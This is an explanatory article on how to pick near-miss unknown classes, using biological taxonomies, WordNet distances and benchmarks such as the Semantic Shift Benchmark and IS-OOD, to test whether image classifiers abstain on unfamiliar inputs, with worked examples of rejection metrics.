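# Choosing near-miss classes to test whether image classifiers abstain on unfamiliar inputs

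## What does it mean for an image classifier to abstain on an unfamiliar image?

An image classifier is a program that labels each picture with a class from a fixed list, which comes from the labels on its training images. A basic classifier always picks a class from the list, even when the picture shows something else. Abstaining means declining to pick. To abstain on unfamiliar images, a classifier needs some way to tell pictures of classes on the list (known classes) from pictures of other classes (unknown classes). The hardest pictures to decline are near misses, which are images of an unknown class that closely resembles a known one.

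Biologists monitor moths by photographing them with camera traps and using a classifier to sort the photographs by species. For *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) trained such a classifier on 636 species from Central America. They also collected 197 photographs on Barro Colorado Island, in Panama, showing 133 species outside that list, and judged 59 of those species likely new to science. Given one of these photographs, the classifier can either output one of its 636 names, which is certain to be wrong, or abstain and leave the identification to a taxonomist.

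A longer list would not remove the difficulty. Almost 160,000 moth species are known, many with very little data, so *A machine learning pipeline for automated insect monitoring* (2024) uses separate models trained on regional lists. According to Chen and colleagues, only 65% of the more than two million species that biologists have described have a record in the main shared database of sightings. By one estimate, 86% of land species have not yet been described. Misidentifying a new or invasive species can hide it in the count of a common one. Misidentification can also cause direct harm in other uses. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an app that mistakes an unfamiliar poisonous mushroom for an edible one.

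### From image to decision

A modern classifier works in stages. A neural network, the encoder, turns the image into features, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture contains. A final layer combines the features into one number per known class. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

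pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The softmax probabilities always add up to one across the known classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". They are therefore conditional on the image belonging to one of those classes, and *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) includes this condition in its formal definition of the task. A classifier that abstains needs another number to decide whether the image belongs to a known class.

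That number is a familiarity score, which should be high for known classes and low for unknown ones. The tester picks a threshold. If the score reaches it, the classifier outputs its top class, and if not, it abstains. Two simple scores serve as the usual baselines:

- The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the probabilities pₖ. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it.
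- The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest of the logits zₖ, taken before the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) put it forward for classifiers with many classes.

MLS and MSP give the same top class for any one image, but they can rank two images in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image logits of 12, 11 and 3. Its MLS is 12, but its MSP is only 0.73 because the second class takes most of the remaining probability. Another image, with logits 4, 1 and 0, has an MLS of only 4 but an MSP of 0.94. One would expect the first pattern from a clear photograph of a known moth with a lookalike among the classes, and the second from an image with weak evidence for every class. Yet MSP ranks the second image as more familiar. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes one part of this problem, which is that probability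 spreads out among similar classes when there are many classes. Vaze and colleagues point out the other part, which is that the softmax discards much of the information in the overall size of the logits.

Published results do not settle whether the maximum logit or a softmax-based score is better. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports gains of over 10% for the maximum logit on some large-scale test sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a softmax-based score generally gives better separation than the maximum logit because it uses the logits of all the classes.

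Testers also need to choose the threshold carefully, because an MSP of 0.9 does not mean that the classifier is right nine times in ten. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The noise still tended to score lower than real digits, so the score was useful for ranking images even though it was not a reliable probability of being correct. In practice, testers set the threshold using scores on known-class images held back from training. The acceptable rejection rate for those images depends on the use. Chen and colleagues chose a limit of 5%, since few taxonomists are available to check what the classifier flags.

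### Three reasons to abstain

One reason for a classifier to abstain on a photograph of a moth is that the species is not among its classes. Any label it chose would then be wrong, however sharp the photograph.

An image can also deserve abstention when its species is on the list but the classifier cannot tell that species from another. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting which known-class images a classifier will get wrong as a separate problem. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a correctly classified image had a higher MSP than a misclassified one 87% of the time. A separate field, selective prediction, studies this kind of abstention. Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas observe in *Towards Combined Open Set Recognition and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Fine-grained Classification* that the field's tests use only classes that appeared in training, so good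 results on those tests are not evidence about unknown classes.

The image may also show too little to identify its subject. Chen and colleagues produced an extreme version of this case when they checked whether their classifier relied on backgrounds. They covered the moth in a set of test photographs, leaving the background and the insect's outline. Accuracy on known species fell from 71% to 1.6%, and MSP separated known from unknown species no better than guessing. The known species were still on the classifier's list, but identifying them would require another photograph that showed the moth.

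Vaze and colleagues restrict their task to the unlisted species. They test whether an image shows a new class, which is separate from whether the model is uncertain. A low MSP or MLS score does not distinguish between the two, since both scores come from the outputs for known classes and can fall for any of the three reasons. With an MSP threshold of 0.8, the classifier above would reject the known moth that has a lookalike. A test of unknown-class rejection counts this as a mistake, although a user who needs the exact species might prefer it.

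### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Two research fields study the rejection of unknown classes. In open-set recognition, a classifier must both name images of known classes correctly and reject images of unknown ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify images that come from a different distribution than the training data. In *OpenOOD*, a shared code base for comparing methods, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that in image classification "distribution" should refer to the labels, so an OOD image is one from an unknown class. Under that definition the two fields have the same aim, and some authors use the terms interchangeably. Lang and colleagues instead treat open-set recognition as a special case of OOD detection, because OOD detection can also cover changes that involve no new class.

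The fields have differed more in how they build tests. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, training on some of its classes and holding out the rest. OOD researchers usually train on a whole dataset and take unknown images from other datasets. Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas connect this difference with two kinds of rejection. A bird classifier might reject a car because it is an invalid input, or a bird of an unlisted species because it is a valid input with no valid label.

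Tests built from other datasets tend to mix two kinds of change. A semantic shift changes which classes appear. A covariate shift changes how the images look, for example through a new camera or setting, while the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines the two formally, using X for the image and C for its class. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(C|X) does not. Under semantic shift, P(C|X) changes and P(X) does not. This definition of semantic shift is an idealisation, because images of a new species nearly always look somewhat different, but near misses come closer to it than most unknown classes do.

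A covariate shift alone is no reason to reject an image. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry dog "should be recognized as dog nonetheless". The moth pipeline described earlier encountered such a shift when its model for Quebec and Vermont reached 86% accuracy on database photographs but 78% on a small set of lower-resolution trap images, although a different mix of species may account for part of the drop. Test results are harder to interpret when both shifts occur together. If every unknown-class image also comes from a different kind of camera, a score can separate the two groups by image quality alone, so the test doesn't show whether the score detects unfamiliar classes.

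Images labelled "near-OOD", a common term in this literature, are not always near misses. For a classifier with ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of bottles and apples as near-OOD because they also show specific objects. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they sorted the test sets by their difficulty for detectors.

### Measuring rejection

Suppose a classifier gives familiarity scores of 9, 8, 7 and 5 to four images from known classes. Three near misses score 7.5, 6 and 4. Three far negatives, images of unknown classes that barely resemble any known class, score 4, 3 and 2.

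AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known-class image scores higher than a random unknown-class image. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% on average. Four known images and three near misses make 12 pairs. The known images scoring 9 and 8 each outscore all three near misses, the one scoring 7 outscores two, and the one scoring 5 outscores one, so the AUROC is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Every known image outscores every far negative, so the AUROC for those is 100%.

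AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how a working system would behave. FPR95 is the share of unknown-class images that the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. With only four known images, the classifier must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold can be no higher than 5. At 5, it accepts two of the three near misses and none of the far negatives. A few difficult known images can change FPR95 a great deal. Without the known image scoring 5, the threshold could rise to 7, and the classifier would accept only one near miss.

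AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers all thresholds. If known images are the ones to find, precision is the share of accepted images that are known, and recall is the share of known images that are accepted. In the near-miss test, lowering the threshold past each known image in turn gives precisions of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. Averaging them, a common way to compute the area, gives 85%. AUPR depends on the mix of known and near-miss images. With ten copies of each near miss, it would drop to 60%, while AUROC would stay at 75%.

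Papers also differ on which group they call "positive". Yang and colleagues count known images as positive in OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues reversed this in version 1.5, and Chen and colleagues follow the later version. The reversal leaves AUROC alone but changes the other two measures, as the worked example shows:

| Measure | Near misses | Far negatives |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, either convention | 75% | 100% |
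| AUPR, known images positive | 85% | 100% |
| AUPR, unknown images positive | 76% | 100% |
| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate, known images positive | 67% | 0% |
| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate, unknown images positive | 50% | 0% |

The two false positive rates measure different errors. If known images count as positive, the rate is the share of unknown images the classifier accepts when it accepts nearly all the known ones. If unknown images count as positive, it is the share of known images the classifier rejects when it rejects nearly all the unknown ones. Readers have to check which convention each paper uses before comparing figures. None of these measures shows whether an accepted image is classified correctly, so thorough papers also report closed-set accuracy, the accuracy on known-class images alone.

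### Why far negatives alone can mislead

In the worked example, a tester with only far negatives would record a perfect result for a classifier that accepts most near misses. Gillert and Freiherr von Lukas found a similar gap in a real classifier. They trained it on 150 bird species and scored whole images with ODIN, a refinement of MSP. The AUROC was 98% against photographs of cars, and the classifier accepted 9% of the cars at the FPR95 threshold. The AUROC was 77% against 50 bird species held out of training, and the classifier accepted 81% of those images. The two tests are not exactly comparable, because the images the classifier was meant to accept in the car test included birds of both trained and held-out species, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

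An image's distance from the known classes as a whole is a poor predictor of how a classifier will handle a near miss. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier can confidently mislabel an unknown insect species that lies close to the boundary of one particular known species.

Testing on far negatives can also make a weaker method look as good as a better one. For their north-eastern American classifier, Chen and colleagues compared MSP with a score based on the distance between an image's features and the centre of each known class. On insects and spiders that are not moths, MSP had an AUROC of 94.3% and the distance score 94.4%. On unlisted moths from the same region, MSP had 86.7% and the distance score 73.6%.

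## How is the closeness of two classes measured?

To choose near misses, a tester needs to measure how close an unknown class is to the known ones. Most testers use a class tree, which puts each class in a broader group, each group in a still broader one, and so on up to a single root. The lowest common ancestor of two classes is the lowest group in the tree that contains both.

### Counting hops in the biological taxonomy

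Biologists place every species in a genus, then a family, an order, a class, a phylum and a kingdom. Lang and colleagues count the steps, which they call hops, from an unknown species up to the lowest group it shares with a known one.

Take a classifier that knows the moth *Abagrotis alternata*, the greater red dart. It receives a photograph of *Abagrotis magnicupida*, the one-dotted dart, which is not on its list. One step up from *A. magnicupida* is the genus *Abagrotis*. *A. alternata* belongs to that genus too, so the distance is 1 hop. Other species are further from *A. alternata*:

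| Hops | Lowest group shared with *A. alternata* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus *Abagrotis* | *A. magnicupida* |
| 2 | Family Noctuidae | *Feltia tricosa*, another moth |
| 3 | Order Lepidoptera | Monarch butterfly |
| 4 | Class Insecta | Honey bee |
| 5 | Phylum Arthropoda | Garden spider |
| 6 | Kingdom Animalia | House sparrow |
| 7 | None below the root | Oak tree |

A classifier usually has many known classes, and Lang and colleagues give an unknown class its smallest distance to any of them:

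d(u) = minimum of hops(u, k) over all known classes k

Suppose the classifier knows *A. alternata*, the honey bee and the house sparrow. *A. magnicupida* is 1, 4 and 6 hops from them, respectively, so its distance is the smallest of these, 1. If the tester retrained the classifier without *A. alternata*, the distance would rise to 4, although the moth would look the same. Hop distance therefore depends on the list of known classes, and adding classes can never raise it.

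The hop count is a coarse measure. The website Pacific Northwest Moths lists 27 species of *Abagrotis* from that region, not including *A. alternata*, and all 27 are 1 hop from it, so the hop count can't rank them by closeness. It also leaves out some ranks that biologists use, such as the tribe and subtribe between *A. alternata*'s family and genus. As a result, a moth from another genus in the same subtribe is 2 hops away, the same distance as a moth from a different tribe of the same family.

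### WordNet and path length

Everyday objects such as plungers and footballs have no biological taxonomy, so testers mostly use WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into concepts and links each concept to broader ones. The image collection ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet. Its full version, ImageNet-21K, has 14.2 million images of 21,841 concepts. ImageNet-1K, a subset of 1,000 classes, is a standard training set for classifiers.

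WordNet has no fixed ranks, so one concept may lie a few steps below the root and another many. A concept can also have several parents, so WordNet is not strictly a tree. When a measure needs a tree, *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) keeps only the parent with the most concepts beneath it.

In a hierarchy without fixed ranks, one concept can be more steps than another from their common ancestor. Path length counts the links on the shortest route between the two concepts, so it includes the steps on both sides. Two concepts with the same parent have a path length of 2, one link up and one down. Brust and Denzler convert a path length d into a similarity with the formula 1/(1 + d), which gives 1/3 for these siblings and 1 for a concept compared with itself.

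Path length counts every link equally, although WordNet's editors divided some groups much more finely than others. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, encountered this unevenness when they looked for near misses under the parents of known classes. The plunger's parent, "hand tool", also covers the can opener. But the lawn mower's parent, "garden tool", covers no other ImageNet-1K class, so the lawn mower has no near miss by this rule.

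### Lin similarity

Lin similarity takes into account how specific the common ancestor is. It measures this by information content (IC):

IC(c) = −log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that fall under c. The root covers everything, so its p is 1 and its information content is 0. A narrow group has a small p and a high information content. The similarity of two concepts a and b is then:

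Lin(a, b) = 2 · IC(ancestor) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

In a hierarchy of 1,000 concepts where each concept counts as part of its own group, a concept at the bottom has an information content of −log₁₀(1/1000) = 3. If two such concepts have a parent that covers 10 concepts, the parent's information content is 2 and the similarity is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. If their parent covers 100 concepts, its information content is 1 and the similarity falls to 0.33. The path length between the two concepts is 2 in both cases.

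Lin similarity is also less sensitive to extra levels than path length is. If an editor inserted one new group between the first concept and its narrow parent, the path length would rise from 2 to 3, while the Lin similarity would drop only from 0.67 to 0.65. But it still depends on the editors' choices. A group with many catalogued members has lower information content than a group with few, so its members get lower similarity scores even if they look just as similar.

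*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) grades a classifier's mistakes with a formula that works for both hop count and information content. The formula subtracts the common ancestor's value from the true class's value. If the value is depth in the tree, the result is the hop count. If it is information content, the result in the example above is 1 for the narrow parent and 2 for the broad one.

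*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) uses Lin similarity to build ImageNet-CoG, a ranking of ImageNet-21K concepts by their closeness to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. It first removes those 1,000 classes and every broader concept above them. "Cat", for example, is removed because "tiger cat" is a known class. It also removes everything under "person", a few potentially offensive concepts, concepts with fewer than 782 images, and any concept that has another candidate beneath it, which leaves 5,146 candidates.

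For each candidate, they computed the Lin similarity to every known class and kept the highest value, just as Lang and colleagues keep the smallest hop distance. They then sorted the candidates by this value and took five levels of 1,000 concepts each, from level 1 (closest) to level 5 (most distant), with small gaps between levels. Because the levels come from a ranking, level 1 is roughly the closest fifth of the candidates, and some of its concepts may not closely resemble any known class.

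Sariyildiz and colleagues wanted to know how well features learned on the known classes help a model learn new ones. Lang and colleagues point out that close classes make this kind of transfer easier but abstention harder. Testers can use the levels for both purposes if they reverse the order of difficulty for abstention.

### Distances from attributes, text and images

Closeness can also be measured by comparing attributes, which are traits that people record for each class. According to Lang and colleagues, Vaze and colleagues used attributes to sort unknown birds, cars and aircraft into easy, medium and hard groups. Suppose annotators recorded 20 visible traits for each bird species, such as wing colour and bill shape. An unknown species that shared 18 traits with a known species would be closer than one that shared at most nine with any known species. Attributes like these describe what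 a photograph shows, but someone has to annotate every class.

A text embedding is a list of numbers computed from a word or passage so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. Computing one doesn't require annotating traits. Sariyildiz and colleagues applied Word2Vec, an early embedding method, to the names and descriptions of ImageNet concepts. Their experiments with Word2Vec and with other WordNet measures led to similar observations about the models they tested.

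A text-based distance probably reflects appearance better when the text describes more. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), one group of people judged the similarity of 100 photographs of natural scenes, and another group judged one-sentence captions of the same scenes. The two sets of judgements had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A class name describes far less than a caption. Brust and Denzler note that "deer" and "forest" are only loosely related in WordNet, while a full description of a deer in a forest is much closer to a description of the forest.

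An image embedding measures appearance more directly. In *A Visual Distance for WordNet*, Pérez-Arnal, Vilalta and colleagues (2018) run the photographs of a class through a trained network and mark each feature as unusually high, typical or unusually low. The profile of the class records the most common mark for each feature. The similarity of two classes is the number of features that are high in both profiles, divided by the number that are high in at least one. If one class has five high features, another has four, and they share three, the similarity is 3/6 and the distance is 0.5. Pérez-Arnal and colleagues left a comparison of this distance with path length and Lin similarity for future work.

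An image embedding has a drawback in a test of abstention because it comes from a network much like the ones under test. If both networks fail to detect the same difference between two species, the embedding will place the species close together for that reason. A taxonomy or list of attributes avoids this problem because it does not depend on any network.

### Does closeness in a tree mean visual closeness?

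Lang and colleagues assume that classes farther apart in a taxonomy look more different. Chen and colleagues describe the same tendency in moths, citing both Lang and colleagues and Vaze and colleagues. Brust and Denzler tested the assumption for WordNet, using the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

For every pair of classes, Brust and Denzler averaged five WordNet similarities, including one based on path length, and five visual similarities. Four of the visual measures compared test images directly, and the fifth was how often five trained classifiers confused the two classes. The WordNet and visual averages had a rank correlation of 0.23. A baseline that used only whether the two classes were the same or different reached 0.17, so the WordNet tree added little. It did add something, because the correlation disappeared when they shuffled the classes at random across the tree.

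The visual measures probably account for part of the weakness. Their agreement with one another averaged only 0.17, compared with 0.89 for the WordNet measures. One of them compares images pixel by pixel, so shifting an image by one pixel can change the result considerably. The confusion counts are more relevant to near misses, and correlated with WordNet similarity at 0.39, against 0.21 for the baseline. A tree therefore gives some indication of which classes a classifier will mix up, but a tester who relies on it alone will misjudge many pairs.

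These correlations also cover all pairs of classes, and most pairs in CIFAR-100 are unrelated, such as orchids and tanks. The correlations therefore don't show whether a species at 1 hop looks more like a known species than one at 2 hops does. Lang and colleagues found less direct evidence that it does: their classifiers generally rejected species more reliably at greater hop distances, though this does not measure appearance.

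They also measured the distance between unknown and known bird species in a network's feature space, grouping the pairs by hop count. When they trained the network to predict broader groups as well as species, unknown birds moved closer to known species of the same genus and further from distant relatives. Feature distances therefore depend partly on the training labels and are not an independent check on how alike two birds look.

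### Where taxonomy and appearance diverge

Distantly related classes can look alike. Many hoverflies have the black and yellow bands of wasps, but flies and wasps belong to different orders, so they are 4 hops apart. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) reports that the football helmet was close to the soccer ball by a network's outputs but distant by path length in WordNet. The two measures gave similar neighbours for the Egyptian cat but very different ones for the mushroom and red wine. A tester who picks near misses only by taxonomy will leave out such lookalikes.

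Backgrounds can also make distantly related classes look alike. In Brust and Denzler's test, the three pairs with the strongest disagreement all matched "forest" with an animal often photographed against a forest-like background. Lang and colleagues found that classifiers trained on birds or insects were worse at rejecting plants and fungi, which are 7 hops away, than other animals, which are 6 hops away. They suggest that plants may seem familiar because they often appear behind the birds and insects in the training photographs.

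Pairs of classes with the same hop count can also differ greatly in how closely they resemble each other. Lions and tigers are 1 hop apart, and most people can easily tell them apart. *A. alternata* and *Abagrotis anchocelioides* are also 1 hop apart, but the species account *Abagrotis anchocelioides (Guenée)* separates them by marks such as a rounder spot on the forewing and a small cluster of black scales. Ranks reflect how specialists chose to divide each group. Chen and colleagues note that moths make up over 100 families and butterflies only seven, all within one order. A moth from a neighbouring family and a butterfly are therefore both 3 hops from *A. alternata*. ImageNet's classes are even harder to compare because they lie at irregular depths, which is one reason Lang and colleagues chose not to use them.

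Members of a single species can also look very different. According to the Strickland Entomological Museum's *Species Details*, male *A. alternata* have dark red-brown forewings, while females are usually a lighter orange-brown. The caterpillar, which has its own English name, the mottled gray cutworm, looks like neither. The taxonomic distance between all three is zero, but a classifier trained mostly on males might rate a female as less familiar than a male of another species. Chen and colleagues reduced this variation by using a separate classifier to remove images of non-adult moths.

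Taxonomists also revise the tree. Lafontaine described *A. magnicupida* only in 1998, so an older class list could not include it. Goldstein and Nelson (2017) discuss eastern populations of *A. nefascia* that an earlier specialist had described as a race of *A. crumbi*. A tester who compared old and new lists by name could mistake these moths for an unknown species 1 hop from a known class that already includes them. Such changes are common. A single volume of papers on moths of the Americas added a new genus, 14 new species and numerous name changes (Schmidt and Lafontaine, 2018). If taxonomists move a species into a new genus of the same family, its distance from the species in its old genus rises from 1 hop to 2.

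DNA comparisons can measure relatedness without relying on taxonomic ranks. To judge whether moths from Barro Colorado Island were new to science, Chen and colleagues compared a short stretch of each moth's DNA with a reference database. They counted a moth as new if its DNA differed from the closest match by more than 1.5%, a common threshold for separating sibling species. But this percentage measures ancestry, and two species well past the threshold may still look almost identical in a photograph.

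## How are near-miss classes chosen for ImageNet classifiers?

Many tests of unknown-class rejection use small image datasets. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 87% used CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. ImageNet offers far more choice because a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K leaves about 20,000 classes of ImageNet-21K unused, all of them in the WordNet hierarchy.

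Testers choose among the unused classes in two ways. Some use the hierarchy to find classes close to the known ones. Others run a classifier on the unused images and keep the images it wrongly scores as familiar.

In both cases, taking unknown images from the same collection as the known ones removes some misleading differences between them. Kim and colleagues describe one such difference in a test outside ImageNet. Resized LSUN, a popular set of shrunken scene photographs, contained noise from poor image processing. Earlier work that used CIFAR-100 as the known classes had reported an AUROC of 98.2% on this set for a method that measures distances between features. When Kim and colleagues resized the photographs properly and used 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes as known, the same method scored 51.8%, close to guessing. The smaller set of known classes may explain part of the drop, but the noise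 had clearly made the original test too easy.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, object that many tests leave unclear what kind of novelty they measure. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the "unseen" images might be birds or random noise. Their own test uses WordNet to divide unknown classes into an Easy and a Hard split. Vaze and colleagues had described the procedure in their 2021 paper:

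1. Start with ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K that leaves out small classes and has about 11,000 in total.
2. Remove the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, which are the known classes.
3. For each remaining class, measure the path length in WordNet to every known class, and add up the 1,000 results.
4. Sort the classes by this total. Take 1,000 classes with low totals as the Hard split and 1,000 with high totals as the Easy split, with 50,000 images in each.

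With a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, MLS had an AUROC of 78.7% on the Easy split and 72.8% on the Hard split. A more elaborate method, ARPL+, learns a reference point for each known class to represent everything outside that class. Its AUROC was 79.3% on the Easy split and 74.0% on the Hard split.

The choice of unknown classes mattered much more than their number. When Vaze and colleagues picked unknown classes at random and raised the number from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. Openness, an older measure of difficulty, depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes, so it is the same for the Easy and Hard splits.

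Adding up the distances to all the known classes is a questionable way to find near misses. If there are three known classes, an unknown class with path lengths of 2, 14 and 14 to them is a sibling of one of them, and its total is 30. An unknown class with path lengths of 8, 8 and 8 has no close relative among them, but its total is 24, so the sum ranks it as harder. The hop distance of Lang and colleagues and the ImageNet-CoG ranking both use only the closest known class, so they would put the sibling first.

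The total also depends heavily on how finely WordNet's editors divided each branch, since one extra group directly above an unknown class would add 1,000 to it. The Hard split therefore probably leaves out some near misses and includes some classes that resemble no known class in particular. The selection procedure uses no images, although a software paper, *probly* (2026), describes the split as containing the classes most confusable with the known ones in both appearance and meaning.

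### Near ImageNet-200

Kim and colleagues use the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet-1K, as their known classes and draw their unknown classes from the other 800. They count an unknown class as a near miss if it falls under the WordNet parent of at least one known class. For example, the can opener is a near miss because it falls under the parent of the plunger, a known class.

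Near ImageNet-200 contains the 10,000 validation images from 200 of the qualifying classes, chosen at random. The other 206 qualifying classes were discarded. The remaining 394 classes, which have no known class under the same parent, served as auxiliary outliers for the methods that need them.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues built three sets of far negatives from other collections: 32 classes of food, 45 of objects and 82 of scenes. They searched WordNet for the keywords in each class name, including variants such as plurals, and removed the class if a matching concept was an ImageNet class or had one as a sibling, ancestor or descendant. These are some of the AUROC results for a ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50:

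| Rejection method | Near ImageNet-200 | Food | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.5% | 80.7% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| ReAct, which caps unusually high features | 75.3% | 68.2% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| OpenMax, which models extreme feature values | 75.6% | 67.5% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| Energy, which combines all the logits and trains on auxiliary outliers | 77.9% | 63.5% | 84.5% | 77.7% |

MSP did worst on the near misses, by 3 to 6 points. The other three methods did worst on food, even though Kim and colleagues had removed every food class with a close relative in ImageNet. MSP also did worse on food at the FPR95 threshold, where it accepted 87.5% of the food images, compared with 82.3% of the near misses. Distance in WordNet therefore doesn't guarantee that a class will be easy to reject.

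A shared parent also doesn't guarantee that a class will be hard to reject. A can opener and a plunger are both hand tools, but few people would mistake one for the other. Near ImageNet-200 contains both pairs like this and pairs that do look alike, and its average result combines the two.

### Treating similar classes as known

Recalcati and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes instead of objects. It was trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place, and the unknown images came mostly from ImageNet-1K. An ImageNet photograph labeled "bed" often shows a bedroom, and "bedroom" is one of the classifier's classes. Similarly, the classifier labeled a photograph of a mountain tent "campsite". A test that treated every ImageNet photograph as unknown would count such sensible answers as errors.

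Recalcati and colleagues decided for each ImageNet class whether the classifier should accept or reject it. They matched the ImageNet and Places365 classes to WordNet concepts and averaged three path-based similarity scores. They then moved the ImageNet classes most similar to a Places365 class to the known side of the test. They used three cut-offs, moving 56, 90 and 140 of the 1,000 classes. The resulting tests have between 21,000 and 26,000 images on each side.

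They also made versions by hand, counting an ImageNet class as known if it appears in Places365 or is an object people typically associate with one of its scenes. This moved 356 classes. WordNet's hierarchy mostly groups things by kind, so it places a bed with other furniture rather than close to a bedroom. The hand-made versions also include photographs from SUN397, another collection of scenes.

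The AUROC results below include OODL, a method that trains a separate detector on features from one of the network's layers:

| Test | MSP | MLS | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of house numbers as unknown | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet as unknown, without 32 shared classes | 64.4% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| 56 ImageNet classes moved by WordNet similarity | 64.0% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| 140 ImageNet classes moved by WordNet similarity | 62.3% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
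| 356 ImageNet classes moved by hand, stricter rule for SUN397 | 69.6% | 75.9% | 67.5% |

Nearly all of the drop came from replacing house numbers with ImageNet photographs. Using WordNet similarity to move classes to the known side lowered all three scores slightly further, even though it removed the closest classes from the unknown group. This is probably because the classifier now had to accept photographs of objects, which look unlike the scenes in its training data. In the version made by hand, MSP and MLS were 5 to 6 points higher than in the test that moved no classes, but most of the known images in that version were scenes from SUN397, which may account for the rise. The table therefore gives little information about how much harder near misses are than other unknown classes.

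The choice of labels can change which method looks best. OODL had the highest AUROC on the WordNet versions, while MLS had the highest on the hand-labelled version. Recalcati and colleagues warn that some of the hand-made labels may match the classifier's biases. For example, the classifier tended to label photographs of dogs "veterinarian's office" whatever the background. If the annotators counted dogs as known, confidence in this wrong answer raised the classifier's score.

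Some of its other errors were unrelated to WordNet distance. It labeled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as "bank vault", probably because they are round.

### Grading images by degree of shift

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, question the division into known and unknown. They compare it to the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. Likewise, they argue, no exact amount of difference from the training images makes an image unknown. Under the usual labels, for example, "African bush elephant" can count as an unknown class when "African elephant" is a known one.

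The IS-OOD test measures how far each image has shifted from ImageNet-1K instead of dividing images into known and unknown. It scores semantic shift and covariate shift separately, using features from CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar features.

Long and colleagues first used text alone to learn how to split CLIP's features into a semantic half and a covariate half. They trained the split so that changing only the object in a phrase, as from "a sketch of a dog" to "a sketch of a cat", would mainly affect the semantic half. Changing only the style, as from "a sketch of a dog" to "a blurry photo of a dog", was meant to mainly affect the covariate half. They then applied the same split to image features.

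To check the split, they used each half to classify ImageNet-1K images. The semantic half reached 67.5% accuracy, close to the 70.1% reached with the complete features. The covariate half reached only 7.3%, but random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so it still contained some information about the object.

They then compared each ImageNet-21K image with the ImageNet-1K images, one half at a time. In each half, they recorded the distance to the tenth-closest ImageNet-1K image, since the closest might be a fluke. They divided the distances into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, producing 64 groups with about 11.6 million images in total.

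The groups vary widely in size. The group with the least semantic and least covariate shift has 472,201 images, and the one with the most semantic and least covariate shift has 898. In ImageNet-21K, the images that differ most in content usually differ in style too. Long and colleagues left the smallest groups out of their results.

They tested eight rejection methods with a ResNet-50. For six of them, AUROC rose by almost 40 points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. MSP gained an average of 5.6 points per level. The other two methods, GradNorm and RankFeat, gained only about 1 point per level, so they seem to rely on something other than the content that CLIP detects. Covariate shift had a smaller effect, changing MSP's result by about 2 points per level.

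Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 artistic styles to cover larger covariate shifts. Many methods became better at rejecting images as the style became more extreme. In practice, rejecting such an image would be a fault if it showed a known object.

The gap of almost 40 points is much wider than the gap between the Easy and Hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, but part of it comes from images that a classifier should accept. Long and colleagues kept the doubtful images and graded them, so the lowest level of semantic shift can include a photograph labeled "athlete" that also shows a T-shirt, a known class. Accepting that image as a T-shirt is reasonable but lowers the AUROC.

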